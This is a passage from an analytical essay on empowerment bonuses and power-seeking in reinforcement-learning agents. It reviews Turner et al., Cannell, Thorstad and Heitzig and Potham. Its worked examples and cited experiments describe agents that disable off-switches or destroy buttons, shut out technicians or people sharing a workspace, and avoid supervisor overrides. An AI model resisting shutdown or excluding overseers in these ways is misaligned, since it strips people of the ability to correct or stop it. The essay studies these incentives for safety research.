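The first part is the information that the actions carry into the outcome, with its maximum taken to be true empowerment. The second is the decoder's error. Hayashi and Takahashi then equate p(z|h) with the optimal policy π* and the decoder q with the mixture ζ, adding up the divergence over the k steps. The decoder's error thereby becomes Self-AIXI's penalty:

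variational empowerment = empowerment − D(π*‖ζ)

As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and D approaches zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum, and that the agent therefore finds and maintains states with many options.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two terms on the right are separate. Reducing D to zero makes the estimate equal the true value without increasing the true value.

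Suppose an agent starts in an open hall, where its true empowerment is 5.93 bits. The only reward is in a cell whose door locks behind the agent, and every action inside the cell has the same result, so empowerment there is zero. If D is 2 bits at the start, variational empowerment is 5.93 − 2 = 3.93 bits. The optimal policy is to enter the cell. As the agent learns this policy, D falls to zero, but variational empowerment also falls to zero because the agent ends up in the cell. Hayashi and Takahashi write that each step that lowers D raises variational empowerment. This is true if the agent's situation stays the same, but power-seeking depends on which situation the agent moves to.

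Equating the decoder with a policy is also problematic. A decoder estimates which actions produced a given outcome, whereas a policy gives probabilities for the next action based on the past. In a deterministic world, multiplying the policy's probabilities along a sequence of actions gives p(z). If that product were also p(z|h), the ratio between them would always be 1, its logarithm would be zero, and the actions would carry no information in any deterministic world. But empowerment is well above zero in the open grid, which is deterministic.

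Their convergence result even counts against an intrinsic drive for power. In the limit, Self-AIXI earns as much reward as the optimal policy. Hayashi and Takahashi note that designers can reduce the weight on an empowerment term so that external reward eventually dominates. An agent that follows the reward-optimal policy seeks power where power helps it get reward, which is the familiar instrumental kind of power-seeking. Any separate drive for power would have to appear earlier, while the agent is still learning.

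The paper also gives a simpler example that does hold. An agent can enter either of two regions with the same short-term reward, one of which offers more control. An agent that values empowerment chooses the region with more control, while an agent interested only in the short-term reward has no preference. This is the argument from ties again, and it assumes the motive that the derivation was meant to establish. The paper contains no experiments, and its theory assumes unlimited computation and an agent that already counts the true environment among its hypotheses. It gives little reason to think that capable agents maximise empowerment unless their designers give them that motive, as they do when they add an empowerment bonus.

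### Empowerment as a goal that most goals share

Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) uses "power-seeking" and "empowerment" as names for the same sub-goal, which serves nearly all final goals. He wants to build AI that maximises people's empowerment instead of its own. He says that an AI that maximises only its own empowerment "does not love or hate us, but simply does not care", and he expects it to seek knowledge, wealth, influence and immortality.

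In the discussion below the essay, Cannell puts the claim in symbols. Let V(wₜ) be the value of the world at time t according to someone's unknown values, and let P(wₜ) be that person's power at the time. Then, as γ approaches 1,

the best plan for Σ γᵗP(wₜ) ≈ the best plan for Σ γᵗV(wₜ)

In other words, someone who cares enough about the distant future should do roughly what a pure power-seeker would do. Cannell says this holds for a wide class of values but not all, and he relies on existing convergence results instead of proving it. The claim requires a long planning horizon and a P that captures long-term power. A measure that looks only five steps ahead might rank a pile of money no higher than an empty table of the same size.

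Charlie Steiner objected that an AI that wants a person to be powerful would oppose that person using their power, because using it depletes it. Cannell accepted that long-term empowerment favours saving power over using it, and suggested relying on learned human values for the short term. The objection also applies to a bonus for an agent's own power, which suggests that rewarding power directly could be worse than leaving the agent to seek it as a means. An agent that gathers materials only to build a bridge uses them up on the bridge. If it is also rewarded at every step for the options those materials give it, using them reduces that reward, so it will delay or avoid using them unless the task reward is large enough.

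Another commenter, JenniferRM, imagined a person who decides to die after 500 years of a full life. An AI maximising that person's empowerment would try to prevent the death, because a dead person has no empowerment. Cannell agreed that the AI "would not want you to ever give up", and later argued that any fully successful alignment method would also prevent suicide. JenniferRM objected more broadly that if people have to overpower or negotiate with a machine to lower their own empowerment even slightly, its designers have failed to make it corrigible (willing to accept correction). Shortening the AI's horizon would not solve the problem of the person who wants to die, since death reduces empowerment to zero at any lookahead.

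A third objection came from an experiment that used a reward of the same basic form. In *Assistance via Empowerment*, researchers trained a software copilot to help people land a simulated spacecraft, using the task reward plus a weight times the pilot's empowerment. At some weights the copilot helped pilots land, but when the weight was too high, it tended to override them and hover, since a craft close to the ground has fewer places to go. Cannell replied that this was partly a matter of choosing the right weight, and that the game was too short for his convergence claim to apply. He argued that landing safely would be the empowering choice if fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life ahead after landing.

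That reply protects his thesis by limiting it to long horizons, so critics can't use the thesis against a short-horizon bonus. Empowerment over a few steps poorly approximates what most long-term goals require. But the hovering copilot also shows that a short horizon doesn't make the bonus harmless. The copilot took control from a person to preserve options that the person wanted to give up.

Cannell reports a similar result from Franzmeyer and colleagues, who trained an assistant to increase another agent's choices in a grid world. With a long enough planning horizon, the assistant moved out of the way so the other agent could enter a narrow tunnel and collect a large reward at the end. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the entrance because the tunnel offered fewer choices.

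## Whether bits of empowerment measure power over people

The hovering copilot and the assistant that blocked the tunnel both preserved options in ways that harmed someone else, whereas an agent alone on a grid has no one to have power over. If a bit of empowerment sometimes measures control over people and sometimes only access to another grid cell, we can't tell much about a bonus's danger from its size. The best-known theorems about power-seeking don't solve this problem by themselves, because they use a different measure, POWER.

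### POWER compared with empowerment

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives every state a number. Let V*(s) be the discounted total reward that the best policy for R would collect, starting from state s. Then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

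where E[…] is an average over many reward functions, from a distribution that the analyst chooses. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's present state, which it can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the expected value of one such number. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks, its POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two. If it can choose among k such states, its POWER is k/(k + 1) and its empowerment is log₂k bits.

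| Permanent states on offer | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 2 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 9.97 |

Both measures rank these situations in the same order, but going from 64 options to 1,000 raises POWER by about 1.5 per cent and empowerment by two thirds. POWER levels off because an agent with 64 options can already do nearly as well as possible at most goals. An empowerment bonus keeps rewarding additional options even when they are almost no use to the agent.

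In other cases, empowerment and POWER disagree about which situation is better. Empowerment considers only a single moment n steps ahead, and Turner and colleagues show that its value can therefore depend too much on the choice of n. For example, suppose a cart must return to its depot after each visit to one of two shops. From the depot, looking 1 step ahead gives 1 bit of empowerment, because the cart could be at either shop. Looking 2 steps ahead gives zero, because the cart will be back at the depot whichever shop it visited. The value keeps alternating as n increases, whereas POWER settles to a limit as γ approaches 1.

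In their other case, an agent walks through one of two doors and then into one of two final rooms, where it stays. The first agent's door determines its room, while a second agent can reach either room from either door. Both agents have 1 bit of empowerment at lookaheads of 1 and 2, since two readings are possible each time. But the second agent can have both the better door and the better room, while the first may have to give up one of them. With random rewards as before and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.62 for the first agent and 0.67 for the second. Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could handle such cases if it measured how much information actions give about the whole trajectory, which would give the second agent 2 bits and the first 1.

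Neither disagreement concerns other people. In both measures, a person is part of the environment, like the doors, so a POWER bonus used in place of an empowerment bonus would not measure power over people either.

### What the theorems prove

The theorems compare states by their options. One state has at least as many options as another if the futures available from it include a copy of the other's futures with some state labels swapped. Turner and colleagues prove that the state with more options has at least as much POWER for "most" reward functions. "Most" means that if you reassign any reward function's numbers to the states in every possible way, the state with more options has the greater POWER under at least as many of the resulting functions as the other state does.

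Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited run. For most reward functions, such an agent prefers to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes, if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes. So the agent tends not to end up in any particular state for ever, and shutdown is often a single permanent state. In the video game *Pac-Man*, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes available. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions on the game's states, although few of these functions resemble the game's actual score.

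The results assume a finite number of states, an agent that behaves optimally and an environment with certain symmetries. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the full state. They also don't claim that seeking POWER is always optimal. In one of their examples, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but when rewards are random, the action leading to lower POWER is optimal two thirds of the time.

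Counting reward functions is mostly unnecessary for an empowerment bonus, because the designers have already chosen a reward function that gives shutdown the lowest possible score. So the case against the bonus depends little on the theorems or on whether their assumptions hold.

The theorems also don't cover power over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say they don't "yet formally understand if, when, or why" seeking POWER tends to disempower others.

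### A button and a notebook

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, considered penalising empowerment, rather than rewarding it, to discourage robots from causing accidental damage. A cleaning robot should preferably not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water there. Since empowerment measures what an agent could do, penalising it might keep the robot out of such situations.

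Amodei and colleagues write that empowerment measures "precision of control over the environment more than total impact," and they give two examples. An agent that can choose whether to press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses gets only 1 bit of empowerment from that choice. But if someone nearby is writing down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, even if the notes affect nothing else. With five possible actions and a lookahead of 10, that maximum is 23.22 bits, about three times what the same agent gets from moving around the open grid.

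They define empowerment by the state of the environment, so the notes count even if the agent can't see them. Under the sensor-based definition, they count only if the agent can read them. The button is worth at most 1 bit under either definition.

A penalty on empowerment would therefore discourage the wrong things. It would be very small when the robot kept its hand on the button and large when it stayed near the note-taker, so the robot would have a reason to avoid people who record its behaviour. Amodei and colleagues also point out that the robot might destroy a vase to remove its option of breaking it later. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents tend not to break a vase immediately, because that would reduce their options. Rewarding options may thus protect the vase, though only because an intact vase can still be broken. A penalty could also lead the robot to disable itself,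 since an agent that is off has no empowerment to penalise.

Amodei and colleagues still thought the idea worth pursuing, because such a simple measure captures a very general notion of influence. But their counterexamples weaken arguments on both sides of the dispute about the bonus. Critics can't infer danger from a large number of bits, which may be harmless, as the notebook shows, and defenders can't infer safety from a small number, because bits don't measure how many houses lose power.

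### What local sensors hide

Defenders of the bonus rely on local sensors to hide distant gains from the agent. Suppose the button is in a control room and the robot's sensors cover only that room. If pressing the button changes nothing in the room, being able to press it adds 0 bits of empowerment, so the bonus gives the robot no reason to look for it.

But the bonus gives the robot no reason to leave the button alone either. Suppose the control room has a magnetic lock that opens when the power fails, and an open door doubles the number of positions the robot can reach within its lookahead. Pressing the button then raises its empowerment by 1 bit, whether the blackout affects a million houses or a single lamp. Because the robot's sensors are limited, the bonus neither rewards power over the houses for its own sake nor counts the harm to them. The task reward counts that harm only if the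 designers included it.

The people in the houses lose their electricity because it happens to be connected to the robot's door. The robot in this example has no goal involving them. A more direct conflict arises when a person and an agent affect the same thing.

### A person who moves the object

In a hypothetical example, an agent can put an object in any one of four positions, and its only sensor shows where the object is afterwards. If nobody interferes, it follows from the definition of empowerment that the agent has log₂4 = 2 bits of empowerment at a lookahead of 1.

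Now a person shares the workspace. Half the time, after the agent acts and before it looks, the person moves the object to one of the four positions at random, possibly the one it was already in. The object ends up where the agent put it with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, and in each of the other positions with probability 1/8. Since all four choices are equally reliable, the agent can convey the most information by choosing among them with equal probability. Its empowerment is

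E₁ = 2 − [5/8 · log₂(8/5) + 3/8 · log₂8] ≈ 2 − 1.55 = 0.45 bits

If the agent can shut a door that keeps the person out, its empowerment returns to 2 bits, a gain of about 1.55 bits. A greedy agent that looks one action ahead therefore has a reason to shut the door immediately, unless the task gives it a stronger reason to leave it open. The agent only has to learn that the object is more likely to stay where it was put when the door is shut. It can learn this without a long lookahead, a wide view or any concept of a person.

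The loss depends on how the person behaves and on what the agent can sense. The same definition gives these values:

| What happens after the agent acts | Empowerment (bits) | Gain from excluding the person (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time, the person moves the object at random | 0.45 | 1.55 |
| The same, but the agent also senses whether the person intervened | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, the person puts the object in one fixed position | 0.81 | 1.19 |
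| The person always puts the object in one fixed position | 0 | 2.00 |
| The person always moves the object one position along, in a loop | 2.00 | 0 |

In the last row, the person handles the object every time, yet the agent loses no empowerment because it can allow for the move in advance. So the bonus penalises people's involvement only when it makes the agent's own choices matter less. Unfortunately, correcting an agent usually has that effect. For example, if a supervisor always returns a lever to its safe setting, whatever the agent did with it, the agent gets 0 bits from the lever.

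Salge and Polani's observation that control over a shared variable is a limited resource therefore holds even at a lookahead of 1. The example doesn't show that the conflict will be serious, because the gain would be 1.55 bits whether the object were a toy block or the valve on a town's water supply. An agent also needs a way to exclude the person, and enough weight on the bonus for 1.55 bits to matter relative to the task.

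### The objection that this is the wrong kind of power

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that such results are far from supporting the fear of catastrophe. That would require showing that many intelligent agents would probably pursue something, such as power, to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It is much stronger than the claim that power is useful for many goals. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

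Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, applies this to the definition of POWER. An agent with more POWER is in a better position to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Nothing in the definition implies that the agent gains by disempowering people. In his view, Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown may explain why an agent already bent on disempowering people would be hard to switch off, but not why an agent would want to disempower them.

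He also imagines designers replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network that an agent can never leave, made up of many harmless states such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Either designers can remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, in which case counting states was never a good guide to the agent's behaviour.

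An agent with an empowerment bonus is less able to see through Dreamland, because its reward depends on the number of distinguishable outcomes it can reach. If its sensors can tell 1,000 Dreamland states apart, and it has an action leading to each, it gets 9.97 bits for being there. Designers could conceivably use this to make retirement attractive.

Thorstad is right about the definitions. The best reply, which is argued but not proven, is that maximising a measure can disempower people even if the measure doesn't mention them. They only need to control something that affects the agent's score. People usually control the off-switch, and they also move, lock and use the objects that agents work with. In the shared workspace, the agent has a reason to exclude the person even though it doesn't value power over anyone.

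Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking theorems have less force against the bonus. He objects that we can learn almost nothing from the theorems about the choices designers will make, although those choices largely determine what will happen. With the bonus, we know the designers have chosen to reward the agent for having options. He also doubts that an agent with benign values could easily have had the same values assigned to different states, but the explanation of why a supervisor's corrections reduce the bonus doesn't depend on any such reassignment.

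The reply shows that the agent has some incentive to reduce a person's control in a particular situation, but it doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Whether the agent acts on that incentive depends on its other motives, and a reason to shut one door doesn't amount to a plan to disempower humanity. Thorstad mentions the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that getting rid of people might even reduce the agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

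Empowerment partly supports this. If a person reliably brings whichever of four tools the agent asks for, and the agent can sense which tool arrives, that person adds up to 2 bits to what the agent can bring about. The bonus would give the agent a reason to keep such a person nearby. But a person who ignores the request and brings a tool of their own choosing adds nothing. The bonus therefore favours people who carry out the agent's choices over people who make their own. This counts against the agent exterminating people, but gives little reassurance that it wouldn't try to control them.

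### Measuring people's power instead

Some researchers have responded by rewarding AI systems for the power people have. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a way to train a language model to help programmers without trying to infer their goals. The method selects the longest continuation of a person's text that a language model can predict well enough, and trains the assistant to write it. The assistant fills in boilerplate code, where the person had little to decide, and leaves important design decisions to them.

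A more ambitious proposal replaces empowerment itself. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure how many goals a person could effectively achieve, without assuming that the machine knows which goal the person has. For person h in state s, they define

W(h, s) = log₂ Σ V(h, s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over the possible goals g, and V is the estimated probability that the person would achieve g if they wanted to. The estimate accounts for human mistakes, limited information and the behaviour of others. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, typically 2, so the measure gives more weight to reliable results.

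Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose which of two coins to toss, each with its own pair of outcomes, can achieve any of four goals with probability 1/2, which gives log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome reveals which option the person chose. Their measure therefore tracks the ability to get what one wants, while empowerment tracks the ability to make a detectable difference. With ζ = 1 instead of 2, fully rational people and one goal for each outcome, their measure is never lower than empowerment.

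A machine that allows for human mistakes would also limit how many options it offers. In a simple model, it would offer about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b is how reliably the person picks the best one. With b = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options, whereas a machine maximising the person's empowerment would offer as many as it could.

In a gridworld experiment, one simulated person was behind a locked door, and a machine had no information about where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the machine learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment shows that the machine's objective can produce helpful behaviour in a very small world, but it doesn't test what happens when helping the person conflicts with obeying them.

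Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive most of the formulas from explicit axioms and pay more attention to how power is shared out. They combine the power of different people as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW)

where the sum is over people and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with the least power. This goes some way towards fixing the problem of the million houses. Suppose a million people have equal power and ξ = 1. If a blackout costs each of them 1 bit, P falls by 1 bit. If it costs only one of them 1 bit, P falls by about 0.0000014. Empowerment gives the machine's button the same value in both cases.

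The protection for individuals is limited, though. Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k other people who have 1 bit each can make up for taking away someone's last bit. At ξ = 1, this guarantee covers gains to one other person, but large enough gains to two others can outweigh the loss. Extending the guarantee to gains by a million others would require ξ to be about 20.

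A machine with this objective has no direct incentive to keep the person away from the shared object, because its own empowerment isn't part of the objective. It could still gain power as a by-product. For example, if it does research for people and only it can understand some of the results, it may gain more power than they do. Heitzig and Potham also expect it to sometimes give people false beliefs about one another, if those beliefs help them coordinate and achieve more of their goals.

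In one analysis, a machine has a pause button and a destroy button that a person can press, and the machine can disable either one. While it is running, its help gives the person more power. For most settings of the model, it disables the destroy button, because once destroyed it could never help again, but leaves the pause button working. If its help is valuable enough, or it expects the person to use the buttons often enough, it disables the pause button as well.

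## Short lookahead inside a long planning horizon

Like the machine that disables its destroy button, an agent with an empowerment bonus has a reason to stay on, because shutdown ends all its later bonuses. The more of those bonuses the agent counts when it plans, the stronger that reason is.

A five-step lookahead affects only the size of each step's bonus. The planning horizon determines how many steps' bonuses the agent adds together, so an agent with a short lookahead can still plan far ahead.

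*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* computed the n-step empowerment of every state in a gridworld and used it as the reward in ordinary training, so its agents maximised a discounted sum of n-step empowerment with no final step. The agents later learned new tasks faster when the lookahead was longer than one step, but too long a lookahead made them slower. At 32 steps, an agent could reach most of the grid from anywhere, so nearly all positions had the same score. Designers therefore have a practical reason to keep the lookahead short. They also have one to keep the planning horizon long, because a task with rare rewards requires the agent to value rewards far in the future.

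### The value of staying on

Suppose an agent on an open floor has a lookahead of 5 and an empowerment of 5.93 bits, and the weight β is 0.01. Each step it stays on then earns a bonus of about 0.06. If it expects to remain on the open floor, its future bonuses are worth

βE + γβE + γ²βE + … = βE/(1 − γ)

where E is its empowerment at each step.

| How the agent counts rewards | Value of staying on |
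|---|---|
| Next step only (γ = 0) | 0.06 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.59 |
| γ = 0.99 | 5.9 |
| γ = 0.999 | 59 |

The lookahead is 5 in every row. Changing it would matter much less than changing γ, because empowerment grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells within reach. At γ = 0.99, extending the lookahead from 5 steps to 100 raises the total from 5.9 to 14. With a lookahead of 1 and γ = 0.999, the total is 23. So an agent that looks one step ahead can have more reason to avoid shutdown than one that looks 100 steps ahead, if it discounts the future less.

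*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) includes an example with the same sum. An auxiliary reward function gives 1 for every step the agent is on, and the agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. Disabling the switch is worth 1/(1 − γ) more than shutdown, or 100 at γ = 0.99. But the difference between disabling it now and waiting one step is only 1, because the agent can still disable it at the next step. Engineers who checked an empowerment bonus one step at a time could underestimate its effect in the same way.

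A long sum of short-range bonuses still differs from long-range empowerment. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) points out that the information a path of actions carries about a path of states isn't the sum of the amounts at each step. On the open grid, five-step empowerment adds up to 593 bits over a hundred steps, while hundred-step empowerment is 14.3 bits. The sum counts the same nearby options at every step, so it rewards the agent for time spent with options nearby.

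### What it costs to avoid shutdown

Once its task is finished, a robot with even a tiny bonus has a reason to close a door on the technician if doing so costs nothing. Designers can change this by charging the robot an amount c for interfering. It then gains by closing the door if

βE/(1 − γ) > c

With the numbers above, a charge of 1 deters the robot only if γ is below about 0.94. A charge of 10 deters it if γ is below about 0.994, and a charge of 100 if γ is below about 0.9994.

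*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) has a similar threshold for agents without an empowerment bonus. It proves that a trained agent, placed among states it never visited in training, avoids shutdown under most of the goals compatible with its training. The theorem requires γ to be high enough for the agent to gain from reaching some state and returning to it repeatedly, and in both cases a low enough γ removes the incentive.

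A penalty for running time works at any γ. If the penalty is 0.1 per step after the task is finished, the robot loses about 0.04 per step by staying on, even with the bonus. It then has a reason to let the technician in, and perhaps to switch itself off.

Designers could also reward the robot for shutting down, but other rewards can give it a reason to stay on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose only goal is to shut down, but which also receives reward for steps towards that goal. The agent may stay on indefinitely to keep collecting that reward. An empowerment bonus could have the same effect. If a robot earns 1 point for returning to its dock and switching off, it does better at γ = 0.99 to stay on and collect bonuses worth 5.9 points.

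The incentive is weaker if the robot can only delay shutdown. At γ = 0.99, holding the technician off for 100 steps is worth 3.8, and the robot loses only 0.57 from a ten-step pause after which it carries on as before, if discounting continues during the pause. The incentive also depends on how far in advance the robot must act. If the technician will come in 1,000 steps and the robot's only chance to prevent the visit is now, preventing it is worth about 22 at γ = 0.999 but only 0.0003 at γ = 0.99. The robot with γ = 0.99 is short-sighted about that visit because of its discount factor, since both robots have the same lookahead.

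### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the agent can foresee shutdown, can affect whether it happens, and receives no bonus once it is off.

The agent can foresee shutdown without a long lookahead. Many reinforcement learning agents learn a value function, an estimate of the total reward that will follow each state. Suppose that in training, the bonuses stop whenever a technician reaches the switch. The agent first learns a low value for the state in which the technician is touching the switch, then for the state just before that, and eventually for the technician's arrival in the corridor. After enough training, it can respond to the technician while shutdown is still much more than five steps away. But it can't learn this if no one ever switches it off in training and its world model doesn't include shutdown.

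*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses Elliott Thornley's formal model of an agent's influence over shutdown. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g. It can also try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to press the button itself, which raises it. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press. One condition is that the agent doesn't otherwise care what it does to the button, so it has no separate reason to avoid interfering.

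The bonus can supply the preference that this theorem assumes. Reducing the probability of a press from g to f is worth (g − f)·βE/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, reducing it from 50 per cent to 10 per cent is worth 2.4. An agent that can affect the probability only slightly gains correspondingly less, and one that can't affect it gains nothing by trying.

Bonuses end at shutdown because an agent that is off has no empowerment. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) notes that this is true of terminal states in general. Designers could change this part of the reward, though, by giving the agent a matching amount for being off or by using a shaping reward that leaves the best policy for the task unchanged.

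### Three ways of counting the future

A short lookahead limits a greedy agent most. Suppose the agent from the earlier corridor-and-hall example starts instead in a small room, where its empowerment is 4 bits. The corridor (3.46 bits) is 20 steps long and leads to the hall (5.93 bits). If we ignore the gradual changes at each end of the corridor, the greedy agent stays in the room because entering the corridor would lower its empowerment. If it also had a task and counted only the next reward, it would give up at most 0.06 of task reward to stay switched on.

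Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, found that an agent with a five-step lookahead settled near one food source and explored only the area around it. The grid was five cells by five, with food at two opposite corners, eight moves apart. The agent used one unit of energy per step and could not move once it ran out. A ten-step lookahead would have brought the other source within range but required too much computation. Another agent, which maximised the variety of its own actions over an unlimited discounted future, kept travelling between the two sources. The two agents maximised different quantities, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference in their behaviour came from the planning horizon.

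Even a greedy agent can sometimes benefit from distant parts of its world. Salge and colleagues mention earlier studies of networks in which locally computed empowerment reflected how central a position was in the whole network. An agent in such a network may reach a well-connected place without planning to, just by moving to wherever it has more options nearby. It will also respond to a shutdown that would affect its options within the lookahead.

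In a second design, the agent adds up its rewards only until the episode ends. Suppose each episode has a fixed length and the agent doesn't discount. Walking to the hall then increases its total reward if at least 26 steps remain, because the agent loses 0.54 bits at each of 20 steps in the corridor and gains 1.93 bits at each of six steps in the hall. The short lookahead therefore doesn't stop the agent from accepting early losses for larger later gains if enough time remains. Shutdown reduces the total by about 0.06 for every step left, which comes to 5.9 with 100 steps left and 0.3 with five. Options that would become useful only after the episode ends add nothing to the total.

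This protection works only if the agent cannot postpone the end of the episode. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough to produce high scores in some video games. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent with this reward scores well by prolonging the game. They add that an agent with negative rewards will try to end the episode quickly. An empowerment bonus resembles the reward for staying alive, because it is usually positive while the agent is on and zero once it is off. If the episode ends when someone switches the agent off, the bonus rewards the agent for postponing the shutdown.

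When an agent plans indefinitely, only the discount factor limits its incentives. It makes the 20-step walk if γ is above about 0.93, provided it has learned that the hall exists. At γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01, the walk is worth about 1.5 more than staying in the room. The long planning horizon restores the incentive to make such walks whenever they lead to states where the agent has more options nearby.

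A short lookahead limits even this agent in some ways. If the agent will never be within five actions of spending its money, the money adds nothing to its bonus. If a safe takes six key presses to open, its contents start out of range, but pressing the first correct key brings them within range. So an agent that plans ahead may have a reason to press that key if it can sense what happens to the contents.

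The lookahead also limits the size of each bonus. With five actions to choose from, five-step empowerment can't exceed 11.6 bits, however much of the world the agent controls. With β = 0.01, the total bonus therefore can't exceed 11.6 when γ = 0.99 or 116 when γ = 0.999.

This distinguishes a desire to stay on from a desire to acquire everything useful. Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues suggest, without extended argument, that avoiding shutdown will lead agents to accumulate resources. An agent with a short-range bonus gains directly from only a few kinds of resource. But it also gains from resources that keep it running. Suppose it faces a 1 per cent chance of permanent shutdown at each step. At γ = 0.999, its future bonuses are then worth

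βE/(1 − γ(1 − 0.01)) ≈ 5.4

compared with 59 if there were no risk. Removing the risk is therefore worth about 54, whether the agent does so by securing a spare battery or by taking the only key to the room with the switch. It has this instrumental reason even though neither the battery nor the key adds anything to its present five-step empowerment. This reason doesn't extend to resources that neither keep the agent running nor eventually increase its options, so the calculation falls well short of showing that the agent would try to take over the world.

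### Early experiments with death and off-switches

Two older experiments show agents avoiding death or interruption without any empowerment bonus. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, using a curiosity bonus instead of the game's score as the reward. The bonus depended on how badly the agent's model predicted the result of each action. They also removed the signal that normally marks the end of an episode, so the agent's return continued past each death. Death was therefore "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring."

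The agents still learned to avoid dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could predict well after seeing it many times, so it earned them little bonus. In *Breakout*, losing all its lives restored the original wall of bricks, so the agent learned to stay alive and reach less predictable patterns. The bonus for each step measured only how surprising the next observation was, but the agent added up those bonuses, with discounting, over an unlimited future.

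The game and the bonuses continued after each death, so death was more like a pause or a period of dull play for the agent. The incentive to avoid a permanent shutdown could be stronger. On the other hand, a curiosity bonus normally shrinks as the agent learns to predict its surroundings, while an empowerment bonus can continue unchanged. The experiment therefore supports the idea that short-range bonuses can teach an agent to survive, but we can't use it to estimate how strongly an empowerment bonus would do so.

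A year earlier, Leike, Martic and colleagues had tested agents in a small warehouse with an off-switch in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The agent had to reach its goal through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption would stop it until the episode ended. It could first take a longer route to step on a button that disabled the interruptions. The agent received 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 at every step, including while stopped. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, and the agents used a γ of 0.99.

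The researchers wanted an agent that neither sought nor avoided interruption, but the task reward favoured pressing a button that disabled the off-switch. An interrupted run scored about −100, while a successful one scored 50 minus the number of steps. They trained two then-recent agents, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions. Task reward alone taught A2C to disable its off-switch, so the same behaviour in an agent with an empowerment bonus wouldn't by itself show that the bonus caused it.

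Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to how the two agents learned. A2C learned on-policy, evaluating the behaviour it was following, while Rainbow learned off-policy, estimating the value of the best behaviour even when it was doing something else. For Rainbow to ignore the interruptions, they also had to make it learn from the action that was carried out instead of the one it had proposed.

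*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this explanation was incomplete. It analysed agents whose chosen actions a supervisor can override. An algorithm that directly searches for the policy with the most reward has an incentive to get around the overrides. Q-learning, the method on which Rainbow is based, instead converges on the policy that would be best if no one overrode its actions. One version of an on-policy method called Sarsa does the same, while another takes the overrides into account. An agent with a long planning horizon therefore won't necessarily resist interruption, because its learning algorithm may ignore interruptions.

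This reassurance may not extend to agents with an empowerment bonus. Langlois and Everitt's proof assumes that the supervisor's overrides leave the reward for each state and action unchanged. But suppose designers measure empowerment from the actions the agent chooses, and a supervisor often overrides those choices in a corridor. The choices then have less effect on what the agent senses there, which lowers its empowerment and therefore its reward. Even a Q-learning agent could learn to avoid the corridor or disable the overrides. Measuring empowerment from the actions the agent carries out might prevent this, but the proof doesn't cover that case either.

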